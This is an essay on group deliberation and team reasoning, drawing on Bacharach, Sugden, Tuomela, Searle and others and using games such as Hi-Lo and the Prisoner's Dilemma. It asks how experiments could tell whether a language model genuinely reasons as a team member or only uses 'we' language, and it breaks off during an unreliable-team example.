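# Do language models deliberate as a group, or only talk as if they did?

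## What does it mean to deliberate as a group?

Group deliberation is practical reasoning in which a person asks "What should we do?" and works out their own action as part of the answer. In the more familiar kind of reasoning, the person asks "What should I do?", compares their own options and treats other people's behaviour as one of the circumstances. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) describe asking "What should we do?" as a different way of framing a decision, and argue that it explains some human cooperation that standard game theory does not. Their claim builds on the theory of "team reasoning", which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed. It also builds on a similar idea that the philosopher Raimo Tuomela reached by studying collective intentionality, the capacity of several minds to direct themselves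 together at a goal, a belief or a value.

The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model will write "we" and "our team" on request, but nobody can tell whether it then weighs reasons differently or only changes its wording without first knowing how the two differ in people. A very small game illustrates the difference.

### The Hi-Lo game

Ann and Ben each pick Hi or Lo without being able to talk to each other. Each gets 2 if both pick Hi, 1 if both pick Lo, and nothing if their picks differ. Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

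| | Ben picks Hi | Ben picks Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann picks Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hi is so obviously right that the puzzle is hard to see. Suppose Ann asks what she should do. She does best by matching Ben's choice. If Ben picks Hi with probability p, Hi brings her 2p on average and Lo brings her 1 − p, so Hi is better exactly when p is above one third. But Ann has no way to work out p, because Ben's choice depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Knowing that Ben is rational doesn't help, because a rational Ben picks whatever he expects her to pick.

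Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium when neither player could gain by switching alone. Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo both qualify, and the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

Ann, knowing nothing about Ben, could set p, the probability that he picks Hi, at one half and correctly pick Hi herself. But this treats Ben's choice as a coin flip, when he is reasoning from exactly her position. If her argument is good, he will use it too and pick Hi, so p is 1 and her premise is false.

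Suppose Ann instead asks what she and Ben should do. The options are now the four pairs of actions in the table, rather than her own two actions, and Hi-Hi is the best of the four. She can see that without estimating p, so she picks Hi, her part in that pair. When she asked what she herself should do, her answer was conditional on Ben also picking Hi.

### Team reasoning

Gold and Sugden formalize this pattern in *Theories of team agency* (2007) as a schema of practical reasoning, in which a conclusion about action follows by rule from explicit premises about the situation and what the agents want to achieve. For Hi-Lo, the steps are roughly as follows.

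1. Ann and Ben are the members of a team.
2. Each identifies with the team, and both know that they do.
3. Each wants the team to do as well as possible.
4. Among the four pairs of actions, Hi-Hi alone is best for the team.
5. So each should do his or her part in Hi-Hi, which is Hi.

The last step is the unusual one, because in standard decision theory a person justifies an action by its own expected results. Here Ann first justifies the pair of actions, then justifies her own action as part of that pair.

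Ben might not be reasoning this way, and the theorists deal with that possibility differently. Sugden held that a person has reason to act as a team member only with some assurance that the others will too. Bacharach thought that identifying with a team is something that happens to people, depending on how they see the situation, and that it might not happen. In what he called an unreliable team interaction, each player reasons as a team member only with some probability w. A team member then looks for the rule that would be best for the team if everyone reasoning as a member followed it. Suppose that anyone not reasoning as a member plays Lo. If members play Hi, the average payoff per player is 2w² + (1 − w)². If members play Lo, everybody plays Lo and the payoff is 1. Hi is therefore the better rule only when w exceeds two thirds. So a team reasoner who thinks teammates are rare will sometimes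 choose Lo over the cooperative option, because Lo is then better for the team.

Theorists also disagree about whether the team should aim for the largest sum of payoffs or take more account of how the members share them. In Hi-Lo this disagreement doesn't affect what the team should choose, because each outcome is as good for Ann as it is for Ben.

### Group mode and individual mode

Bacharach wanted a formal framework that would avoid certain puzzles in game theory. Petersson (2016) points out in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* that Tuomela wanted a substantive account of what collective action is. Tuomela's central distinction is between the "we-mode", or group mode, and the "I-mode", or individual mode. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), people hold an attitude in the individual mode as private persons and in the group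 mode as group members. Two people can therefore want the same thing in different modes.

Tuomela gives three marks of the group mode and explains them at some length in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*.

A member in the group mode acts for a group reason. Suppose a club has decided to paint its clubhouse. That decision is itself the member's reason to turn up and do the window panes, even if the member has no private wish to see the clubhouse painted.

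Another condition, which Tuomela calls the collectivity condition, is that the members succeed or fail together. His example is a group that intends to build a bridge. In the group mode, the group has a single goal, which each member accepts as "our goal". If the bridge is built, the goal is met for all of them at once. In the individual mode, each person has their own goal. These goals may match perfectly, but they are connected only by an agreement among the people or by a theorist's definition.

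The remaining mark is collective commitment. Members commit themselves to one another and to the group's central aims, and a member who wants to drop out normally needs the group's permission. Because nobody can hold such a commitment alone, Tuomela expects it to last longer than a set of matching private resolutions, which each member could revise at will.

Group deliberation in its pure form is demanding. *Planning in the We-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2017) describes members who take the group's beliefs and intentions as their premises and choose their own actions as if they were parts of a larger agent's body. Someone in the individual mode may act partly for personal reasons and partly for the group, whereas Tuomela's ideal group-mode thinker has only group-centred motives. Tuomela treats the group agent as a kind of fiction that the members construct and that affects what they do, so none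 of this requires a group mind separate from the members.

The marks don't specify what goes on in a member's head. Schmitz (2017), in *What is a mode account of collective intentionality?*, asks what it is for someone to be in the group mode at a given moment, and finds the question surprisingly hard to answer from Tuomela's writings. His best candidate is a kind of readiness, in which thoughts of the group's aims and of obligations to the other members are more likely and more prominent than at other times. But then, Schmitz objects, the mode is no longer something over and above the content of the person's thoughts. This gap matters for anyone who hopes to detect the group mode, because two of the marks concern reasons and commitments, the third concerns the conditions under which a goal counts as met, and none of them describes a process. Team reasoning does describe one, which makes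 it the easier of the two theories to test.

Other philosophers place the collective element elsewhere. John Searle holds that each participant has an intention of the form "we are doing this", which exists entirely in that person's head but can't be replaced by any set of "I" intentions. For Margaret Gilbert, the collective element is a joint commitment. The parties create it together and can rescind it only together, and it entitles each of them to demand that the others conform. Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions of the form "I intend that we do this", sub-plans that fit together, and common knowledge of all of this.

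In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2006) argue that analyses of collective intention in terms of individual mental states are too broad because, in their core forms, they imply that all behaviour in a Nash equilibrium results from collective intentions. Suppose Ann and Ben both play Lo, each only because they expect the other to. Each intends to play Lo and believes the other will, and all of this is common knowledge, but they aren't cooperating. An analysis could exclude such cases by stipulation or by adding conditions, but Gold and Sugden find neither satisfactory. They instead identify collective intentions by the reasoning that produces them. If they are right, an intention with "we" in it is weak evidence of group deliberation, and we also need to know how the agent formed it.

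### Can an individual who cares about the group do the same?

A sceptic will say that all this just describes unselfishness. On this view, Ann picks Hi because she cares about both players, which she can do as an individual.

Tuomela calls that attitude the pro-group I-mode, and Bacharach called a person who has it a group benefactor. In the reasoning that goes with it, pro-group individual reasoning, Ann still asks "What should I do?", but her own goal is now the group's good. In Hi-Lo, she counts the total payoff, so Hi-Hi is worth 4 to her, Lo-Lo is worth 2 and a mismatch is worth 0. These are double her original payoffs, so she should still match Ben's choice, and the threshold for p is still one third. Her new concern for Ben makes no difference because they already wanted the same outcomes.

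Hakli and colleagues make the point with two arguments, which Tuomela reproduces in his reply. (Their version gives each player 3 for Hi-Hi, which doesn't affect the point.) In the first, the reasoner starts from "we intend to maximise group utility", adds that only Hi-Hi does so, and therefore does his or her part by choosing Hi. In the second, the reasoner starts from "you and I intend to maximise group utility", adds that my choosing Hi does so if you choose Hi and my choosing Lo does so if you choose Lo, and can't conclude which to choose. The payoffs and the goal are the same in both arguments, but only the first ends in an action. Hakli and colleagues take this as support for their claim that the group mode is irreducible, meaning that individual-mode thinking, however public-spirited, is never equivalent to it.

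Tuomela relies more on a theorem that Bacharach published in 1999. Bacharach compared two kinds of game with the same payoffs, one for team reasoners and one for benefactors who reason individually. When it is certain that everyone is of the right kind, Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo are both equilibria for the benefactors. Hi-Hi is the only equilibrium for the team reasoners, because they assess the pair of choices as a whole and Lo-Lo is not the best pair. Tuomela reports that the result holds for every game with an outcome that all the players prefer. Lo-Lo remains an equilibrium for the benefactors even though they are certain of each other's goodwill, so the difference between the two arguments does not come from assuming trust in the partner only for the group reasoner.

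Ludwig objects that if Hi-Hi is the only way to maximise group utility, benefactors can see this from the payoff table too and use it as a premise. They know that both want the best for the group and that there is exactly one way to get it, so, he argues, each knows what to do and knows that the other knows. He adds that the second argument contains a false premise, since choosing Lo never maximises group utility.

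Tuomela has a fair answer to the charge that the premise is false. He amends it to say that Lo yields the most utility achievable once the other player has chosen Lo, which is true. His answer to Ludwig's main point is less decisive. He says that in the group mode the group is the primary chooser, while benefactors choose separately and can never be quite sure of one another. If benefactors do reach Hi-Hi together, in his view, it is because of contingent facts about their psychology. He grants that individual reasoning can sometimes do equally well given extra assumptions of this kind, for example that people have made agreements and keep them. He also acknowledges that the theorem supports irreducibility only if group-mode reasoning matches Bacharach's team reasoning and pro-group individual reasoning matches that of Bacharach's benefactors.

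Seumas Miller (not the Miller who wrote with Hakli and Tuomela) challenges that second assumption. Reviewing Tuomela's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asks why an individualist should have to reason only about their own actions, conditional on what others do. Individuals can have beliefs and aims about whole combinations of actions. Ann can believe that Hi-Hi is better than Lo-Lo and make Hi-Hi her end. She knows that Ben can do the same and that neither can bring it about alone, so she intends to play Hi. Miller says her thinking has collective content but is still her own. In a later chapter, *Joint actions*, Miller (2023) concludes that Tuomela's group mode cannot be satisfactorily distinguished from the pro-group individual mode, and that the individualist account is therefore better.

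It seems to me that much of this is a quarrel over the word "individual" — or rather, over who owns a particular inference.

Miller's Ann ranks the joint outcomes first and then works out her part, which is step 5 of team reasoning described differently. Tuomela calls that step a change of agent, while Miller calls it individual reasoning with a collective content. Choices in Hi-Lo can't settle which description is right, because Ann picks Hi for the same reason under both. But they do bear on a distinction both sides can accept, between someone who evaluates combinations of actions and derives their own action from them, and someone who evaluates their own actions in light of predictions about others. The second person, however generous, has no basis for choosing in Hi-Lo without such a prediction.

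### When interests conflict

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who asks "What should I do?" and considers only his or her own payoff gets an unconditional answer this time, which is to defect. Defecting gives 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. When both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

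A team reasoner who adds up the players' payoffs gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection, and so cooperates. (If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, the total would be highest when one player exploited the other, so this result depends on the payoffs and on the choice to add them up.) A benefactor, who reasons individually but wants the highest total, also cooperates, because cooperating makes the total 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. In this game, a change of goal is enough to change a player's choice, even if the form of reasoning stays the same.

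The conflict of interests also raises an objection to team reasoning that does not show up in Hi-Lo. The philosopher Paul Weirich objects that team reasoning can recommend an action that does not maximise the agent's own expected utility, and that such an action is irrational for the agent. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that someone who follows a long-term plan also chooses today's action because the plan as a whole is good, even when another action would look better by itself. On their view, planning coordinates a person with his or her future selves as team reasoning coordinates a person with others, so a theorist who accepts planning has little reason to reject team reasoning. But Weirich would accept the plan only if each step maximised expected utility, so the comparison persuades only those who already accept that kind of planning.

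Tuomela's ideal group members are not tempted by the 5 they could get by defecting, because they have set their private desires aside and the group chooses only among joint outcomes. Miller objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that they still have the option to defect. He argues that a description that omits this option is either incomplete or describes people who have lost their autonomy.

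The Stag Hunt lies between the other two games. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In a typical version, a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, as in Hi-Lo, but here the worse equilibrium is safe because a hare hunter always gets 3. A self-interested hunter should go for the stag only if the probability that the other will do so is above three quarters. For a benefactor, who counts the total for both hunters, the threshold is three eighths, so concern for the group reduces the confidence needed but some is still required. A team reasoner starts from the best pair of choices, stag and stag, and worries only that the partner may not be reasoning as a teammate.

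### What a language model is

A language model is a large network of numerical parameters that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The program usually picks partly at random, so the same model can answer Hi on one run and Lo on the next. Experimenters therefore repeat a question many times and report how often each answer comes up.

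A prompt is the text that a user or experimenter gives the model. It may include the rules of a game, the payoffs, and an instruction such as "you are a member of a team". A prompt affects only the run in which it appears and does not change the model's parameters.

Training changes a model's parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust them until the model predicts a vast body of text well. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. Some developers add midtraining between these two stages, training the model on additional documents before it becomes an assistant. A researcher who wants a group-minded model can prompt a model to be group-minded or try to train it to be.

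Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model computes its answer from all the preceding text, including this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. For example, a model may write "we should both pick Hi" but pick Hi for an unrelated reason, such as the sound of the word. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

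Besides the text a model produces, researchers can record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each word. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is about to cooperate. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs, then check whether its choices change.

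## What would make a model's group deliberation real and not only verbal?

A model can write and choose like a team reasoner without having reasoned as one. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with people, who can act the same way for different reasons.

Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, starts from an example of John Searle's. People scattered around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it begins to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, because the choreography brings everyone to that spot. Only the dancers are doing something together. An onlooker couldn't tell the difference from the movements, but it would help if the rain stopped halfway, because the dancers would carry on while people running from the rain would have no reason to.

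Searle's other example compares two graduating classes at a business school. Both have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, that people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone. In one class, each graduate intends to help humanity by pursuing his or her own interests, and believes that the others intend the same. In the other class, the graduates share these beliefs but also meet on graduation day and make a solemn pact to help humanity together, each by pursuing his or her own interests. The two classes might then lead identical lives, but Searle holds that only the class with the pact has a collective intention.

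Searle aimed the example at an early analysis by Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, that analysis holds that people have a group intention if they intend to do their part and hold suitable beliefs about the other members and the chances of success. The graduates without a pact seem to meet these conditions, yet it is implausible that they act collectively. Searle thought they lack cooperation. Ludwig's more specific explanation is that each graduate intends to help humanity without reference to the others, so none of them intends that they all help.

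Here too, the difference would show if the facts changed. Suppose both classes learn that humanity would gain far more if every graduate gave a tenth of their income to vaccine research, but that donations from only a few would achieve nothing. A graduate without a pact has to estimate whether the others will give, and she keeps her money if she has no reason to think they will. The graduates with a pact already have a joint aim and can change the plan together.

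### A criterion

Searle's own explanation is that the dancers and the graduates with a pact have a special kind of intention, a "we-intention". Gold and Sugden find his criticism of Tuomela and Miller intuitively persuasive but think he begs the question. They use a game called Hawk-Dove, in which two people in conflict over something valuable each choose to play dove or hawk. A dove offers to share but backs down if the other player demands everything, while a hawk demands everything and is ready to fight. Two doves get 2 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 3 while the dove gets 0, and two hawks lose 5 each.

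Suppose that the first player in such encounters nearly always plays hawk, the second nearly always plays dove, and both know it. This is a Nash equilibrium. Gold and Sugden ask what is wrong with saying that the first player has a we-intention to play this combination, by means of her playing hawk and the second player playing dove. Searle could answer that the two aren't cooperating in pursuit of a collective goal, but he doesn't analyse cooperation or collective goals.

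A language model could also write such a sentence, putting "we" in front of any equilibrium, even one in which it takes everything. We can tell that the first player wasn't reasoning as part of a team because she made her choice by expecting the other player to back down. A team reasoner who adds up payoffs would compare the four combinations of moves, find that two doves get 4 between them while a hawk and a dove get 3, and play dove.

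Group deliberation doesn't require the word "we" either, so a model could reason as a team member without ever writing it. In *The subject of “We intend”* (2017), the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid notes general agreement that an attitude of the form "we intend" need not be put into words.

This suggests that a model deliberates in the group mode to the extent that, across varied cases, its choice depends on which combination of actions is best for the group, and not on the wording or only on a prediction of what its partner will do.

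The criterion compares a model's choices across changed cases because a single choice has too many possible explanations. A model can meet the criterion to a greater or lesser degree because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose one model picks Circle in 90 out of 100 runs when both players choosing Circle is best for the group, and in 15 out of 100 when both choosing Square is best. A second model's count drops only from 90 to 80. The first model's choice depends much more on which combination is best for the group.

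The word "alone" is needed because team reasoners use forecasts too. Suppose that in Hi-Lo, Hi-Hi gives each player 2 and Lo-Lo gives each player 1. There is an even chance that the partner is a teammate, and anyone who isn't a teammate plays Lo. A benefactor, who reasons individually for the group's good, may expect teammates to play Hi. She then puts the probability that her partner plays Hi at one half. Her expected total for the pair is 2 if she plays Hi and 1 if she plays Lo, so she plays Hi. If every teammate reasons this way, half of all pairs mismatch and the players average only 0.75 each.

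Bacharach's team reasoner plays Lo because an even chance is less than the two thirds that would make Hi the better rule for teammates. If every teammate does the same, each player gets 1. The benefactor started from the same even chance but took her teammates' behaviour as given, while the team reasoner treated it as part of what she was deciding.

This standard is narrower than Tuomela's. As Hakli and Mäkelä explain, he grounds group intentions in members whose own mental states are intrinsically about things and come with "raw feels", or conscious experience. A model could meet the narrower standard without any experience, because that standard concerns only what the model's choice depends on.

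The criterion also does not require a partner who reasons the same way, or even one who exists, so experimenters can simply describe a partner in the prompt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that I can intend that we push your stalled car even if you are only stretching your calves against it, or if I am hallucinating and nobody is there.

Acting together takes more than each party deliberating as a team member, as an example from Ludwig shows. Three inmates of three distant institutions each dream that an angel orders them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with accomplices they will never meet. By coincidence, they all escape and set off their explosives on the same afternoon. Each believes they are working with others, but intuitively the three do not destroy the bridge together intentionally. Two models could likewise both deliberate as team members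 without acting jointly.

### Four explanations of a cooperative "we"

Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is on a team with another player. Each chooses Circle or Square without communicating. If both choose Circle they get 2 each, if both choose Square they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. The model writes "We should both choose Circle, because that is best for our team", and chooses Circle. At least four explanations fit this behavior, and they predict different behavior if the experimenter changes the case.

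The model chose Circle because the prompt listed it first, and it would have done so without any mention of a team. When the experimenter listed Square first, the model chose Square and wrote an equally public-spirited justification. The team prompt affected how the model justified its choice, but the choice didn't depend on the justification or the team.

**Word-triggered cooperation.** This time the experimenter renames the options "Cooperate" and "Compete", and sets the payoffs so that both players do better if they both choose Compete than if they both choose Cooperate. The model still chooses Cooperate. This case is easier to mistake for group deliberation because a word did affect the choice. But the model is responding to the word's usual association with teamwork, even though the team does better in this game by choosing Compete. How often models do this, and what happens inside them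 when they do, are empirical questions.

In **pro-group individual reasoning**, the prompt also includes an instruction to maximise the total payoff and a record of the partner choosing Circle in eight of the last ten rounds. The model predicts that the partner will choose Circle again, so it chooses Circle too. If the record shows Square in eight of ten rounds instead, the model calculates an expected total of 0.8 for Circle and 1.6 for Square, and switches to Square.

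This reasoning is real. The model has the group's total as its goal and calculates correctly, but it evaluates its own two options against a forecast of what its partner will do. Gold and Sugden make a similar point about altruists, who take account of other people but still act as individuals on their own preferences. An instruction to maximise the total likewise gives a model a goal but leaves open how it reasons towards it. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, that goal alone makes cooperation the right choice whatever the partner does, so a model that cooperates after such an instruction may simply be obeying it.

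Ludwig gives an example of two people who want the same joint result and pursue it in this individual way. Two house painters both want the pair to use a certain brand of paint, but each wrongly believes the other will insist on a rival brand. So each brings the preferred paint in the rival brand's can and secretly refills the other's can with it too. They both get the result they wanted, but neither was following a shared plan, because each was trying to trick the other. A model that reasons "my partner will probably do this, so I had better do that" may not be deceiving anyone, but like the painters, it treats its partner as part of the situation to predict and manage.

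In the group mode, the model chooses Circle because the best combination is for both players to choose Circle, and Circle is its part. If the experimenter changes the payoffs so that the players do best when the first chooses Circle and the second chooses Square, the model chooses Circle as the first player and Square as the second. It does so under neutral labels, in either listing order, and without being told anything about its partner's habits.

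Even this pattern is not conclusive. An individual reasoner with no information might guess that the partner is equally likely to choose either option, and would then make the same choices. A team reasoner whose partner keeps choosing Square may conclude that the partner isn't reasoning as a teammate, and switch to Square as an individual reasoner would. Reordering the options and changing the labels can expose the first two explanations fairly easily. Distinguishing pro-group individual reasoning from the group mode requires games in which they lead to different actions, like the Hi-Lo game with an even chance of a teammate.

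Different explanations may also fit the same model on different occasions. For example, it might respond to the word "cooperate" when the payoffs are complicated and work out the best combination when they are simple.

### What the words switch on

Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a model is only imitating group deliberation. A model that cooperates more when the prompt says "team", even though the payoffs stay the same, might still be reasoning as a member of a group.

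But words have this effect on people too. A remark such as "think about what the department needs" can change how someone sees a situation, and for Bacharach, how they see it decides whether they reason as a team member. Hakli and Mäkelä report Tuomela's similar view that people behave differently once they view themselves as a group. Petersson discusses Tuomela's further assumption that a person can rationally choose to switch between the individual and collective perspectives. None of these theorists thinks that team reasoning is less genuine because something prompted it.

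For a model's group deliberation to be real, words about the group must prompt reasoning about what the group should do. Suppose an employee hears the remark about the department and starts looking for the best division of the work. If the workload changes, so does her idea of what she should do. The same remark triggers only a habit in her colleague, who volunteers for the next task whenever somebody mentions the department, even if the department needs him to finish the last one.

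The same comparison works for a model. The experimenter keeps the team wording fixed and changes which combination of actions is best. If the model's choice changes accordingly, the wording has led the model to use a way of weighing reasons, but if it keeps choosing the friendlier-sounding option, it is only reacting to the wording. Wording may affect whether a model looks for the best combination, but it shouldn't determine which one the model finds.

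This also helps with a harder case, in which the prompt spells out team reasoning, such as "find the pair of actions that is best for both players, then do your part." A model that follows this procedure correctly in new games satisfies the criterion for as long as the instruction applies, much as a person who follows a coach's method is really using it. That would be evidence that the model can reason this way, but not that it tends to do so when nobody asks.

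### Is it only playing a role?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has proposed describing chatbots as playing characters. A chatbot has learned from text how different kinds of people talk, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. On this view, a model that receives a team prompt plays a loyal teammate, and the word "we" is part of that role. This may seem to imply that the model never genuinely deliberates, either as a group member or as an individual.

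Playing a role sometimes involves really doing what the character does. An actor who plays a chess master can move the pieces as the script requires without knowing the rules. But if the director seats a strong player across the board and tells the actor to win, the actor has to play chess to stay in character. An observer can test which of these is happening by changing the position on the board and seeing whether the actor's moves still make sense. Whether the actor believes what his character says is a separate question. Researchers can use probes to study this question in language models.

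A model that cooperates may only be playing the role of a loyal teammate. Loyal teammates in stories typically share, help and make sacrifices, and this is usually also best for the team, which is a good reason to be cautious about treating such behavior as evidence of group deliberation. A convincing test needs cases in which the team does best if the model does something that looks unhelpful, such as staying out of the way and letting its partner take the whole reward. A model that is only playing the role will tend to choose wrongly in those cases.

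Roles are also easy to drop. If a model finds the best combination when the prompt casts it as a "helpful colleague" but not as a "shrewd trader", its group deliberation depends on the role. It may still be real within that role, in the sense that the choice depends on group reasons, but anyone relying on it would want to know how easily a change of prompt can end it.

### Commitment and answerability

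Tuomela and Gilbert both require commitments that the parties make to one another and can't normally drop on their own. It is hard to see how a language model could make such a commitment. Unless a developer adds memory, the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so if a partner complains that it broke yesterday's promise, it has no record of the promise.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a deeper reason for doubt in *Transforming Agency*, where they argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. In Tuomela's account, group members give up some of their natural authority over what they do when they adopt the group's point of view, but if Barandiaran and Almendros are right, a model has no such authority to give up.

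Philosophers disagree about how much commitment group deliberation requires, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert's rule against withdrawing unilaterally may be too strict, and that a weaker rule could let each participant revise the shared intention when circumstances change. Schmid points out that "I intend to do this, but I don't care at all" is a contradiction, while "We intend to do this, but why should I bother?" often isn't, because enough others may do their share anyway. Schmid makes the second point as devil's advocate, before defending the opposite view, that "we intend" belongs to us together in the same way as "I intend" belongs to me. Still, it isn't obvious that thinking "we intend" commits the person who thinks it.

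Team reasoning also requires less than Tuomela's full group mode. Two strangers who play Hi-Lo once can reason as a team even if they can never hold each other to account. So a model's lack of answerability doesn't rule out team reasoning.

Some effects of commitment show up in choices, and experimenters can look for these in a model. Ludwig describes two partners in crime who agree never to confess. The police question them on the terms of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and under stress each comes to believe that the other will probably talk. Both stay silent anyway because of the pact. Ludwig concludes that they frustrated the investigation together, although neither believed that the other was doing his part.

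An experimenter could let a model agree on a plan with a partner and then give it evidence that the partner is wavering. If the model still does its part, its forecast of the partner's behavior can't be the only explanation. This would be evidence of something like commitment, but not necessarily of team reasoning. The model might be reacting to the word "agreed", and a team reasoner in Bacharach's sense might sensibly change course once its partner seems unlikely to be reasoning as part of the team.

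According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on collective intentionality, Max Weber distinguished two ways of depending on other people. A strategic agent acts on a prediction of what others will do, while someone who acts on an assumed agreement relies on others to do what they ought to do. A model may be able to reason in both ways, but its partner can't rely on it in the second way if it can't have obligations. This part of the objection is sound. A model that meets the criterion reasons as a team member does, but it may still not be a member of the team in Tuomela's or Gilbert's sense.

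Barandiaran and Almendros leave room for such a combination. Their case against autonomy in language models rests on theories that tie the mind to a living, acting body, which many philosophers reject. But they also criticise the view that these models are mere statistical parrots. They describe a chatbot as an "interlocutor automaton", which has no purposes of its own but can perform tasks that have a purpose built into their structure. Finding the best combination of actions in a game could be one of those tasks.

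### Is there an individual underneath?

A model may not be an individual with its own interests to pursue, although the comparison seems to assume that it starts out as one and that a team prompt either changes this or fails to. A person who defects in a laboratory game goes home with more money, but a model that defects after being told "you get 5" receives nothing and has only produced the word for defecting. Its "I" may be as superficial as its "we", in which case it makes little sense to ask whether individual calculation lies behind the talk of teams.

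This is less of a problem for team reasoning theorists than it might appear. According to Gold and Sugden, standard decision theory assumes that only individuals are agents, and theories of team agency drop that assumption. On their view, a reasoner can start from either "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" The schema does not require a reasoner to start out self-interested and then overcome that self-interest.

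Ludwig doubts that people need a special mode of intending to act together. If you are pushing a car and somebody comes to help, you come to believe that they intend to push it with you, you accept the help, and you go on pushing as before. Ludwig finds it implausible that your intention has become a different kind of state. If he is right, even people may not change from an "I" mode of intending to a "we" mode, but only change what they are trying to do and which facts affect it.

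A model's individual mode can also be defined by what its choice depends on. A model is in individual mode to the extent that its choice depends on the payoffs labelled as its own and on a forecast of what its partner will do. It may show this pattern under one prompt and the group pattern under another. It may also show neither, and choose whichever option comes first or sounds better.

The objection matters for designing experiments. Suppose a model makes the same choices whether the prompt says "you are on a team" or "you are playing for yourself". The model may be calculating as an individual in both cases, unaffected by the talk of teams, or it may not be calculating at all. To tell which, the researcher has to vary the model's own payoffs under the "playing for yourself" prompt and check whether its choices respond. If they don't, "I" is also only a word for this model, and the comparison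 isn't evidence of anything specific to "we".

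## Which choices can tell group reasoning from individual reasoning?

Players can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they reason as members of a group, but they can also do so for other reasons, most obviously altruism. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a player gives 60% of the weight to her own payoff and 40% to the other player's. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 to her, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. Cooperating against a defector is worth 2.2, more than the 2 she gets by defecting. So she cooperates whatever she expects the other player to do, without asking what "we" should do. With these payoffs, any weight above one third on the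 other player's payoff is enough to make her cooperate.

A dislike of unequal outcomes can have a similar effect. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt model people who lose some satisfaction for every point they are ahead of or behind someone else. If a player loses more than a third of a point for each point she is ahead, she prefers both players getting 3 to getting 4 while the other gets 1, so she cooperates when she expects the other player to.

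A language model may also be obeying its prompt. Altruism, fairness, obedience and the group mode all predict the same choice here, so a high rate of cooperation can show little more than that a model isn't maximising the payoff labelled as its own.

### Why caring about the group doesn't select Hi

In the Hi-Lo game, both players always get the same payoff. If each player values the total of both payoffs, the numbers double, to 4 for Hi-Hi and 2 for Lo-Lo, and both outcomes remain equilibria. Colman and colleagues point out that valuing a weighted average of the two payoffs changes nothing. With weights of 60% and 40%, Hi-Hi is still worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2. The other outcomes also keep their values, and this holds for any weights that add up to one.

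Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, extends the point to three families of motives. He separates the money a player receives from what the player cares about, and asks for each family whether any motive in it makes Hi-Hi, but not Lo-Lo, an equilibrium.

Fairness can't single out Hi-Hi over Lo-Lo, because both players get the same payoff in every outcome of Hi-Lo. No fixed weighting of the two players' payoffs can either, even one with negative weights. A player whose weights add up to less than zero would rather mismatch than match, which rules out both Lo-Lo and Hi-Hi.

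The remaining family is reciprocity, in which people make sacrifices to reward kindness and punish unkindness. Suppose Ann and Ben both pick Lo. Given Ben's choice, Ann gave him the most she could, which was 1. She hasn't been unkind, so he has nothing to punish, and switching to Hi wouldn't reward her because it would leave her with nothing. The same is true for Ann, so Lo-Lo is still an equilibrium.

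In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might cooperate because of group reasoning or ordinary concern for the other player. In theory, Hi-Lo separates the two, because such concern isn't enough to explain why a player chooses Hi.

The plain version of the game is a poor test in practice. According to Colman and colleagues, almost 100 per cent of people chose Hi in an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. Some of them may have chosen it because they treated the other player's choice as a coin flip. Fully rational players can't justify that guess to each other, but an unjustified guess can still cause a choice, and an experimenter wants to know the cause. A model may also pick Hi just because 2 is a bigger number than 1.

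### An unreliable team

A better test makes the best joint plan depend on something the experimenter can vary. Bacharach's unreliable team provides one.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator loses 3. Each player is in the group mode with probability w and otherwise defects. Their payoffs total 6 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

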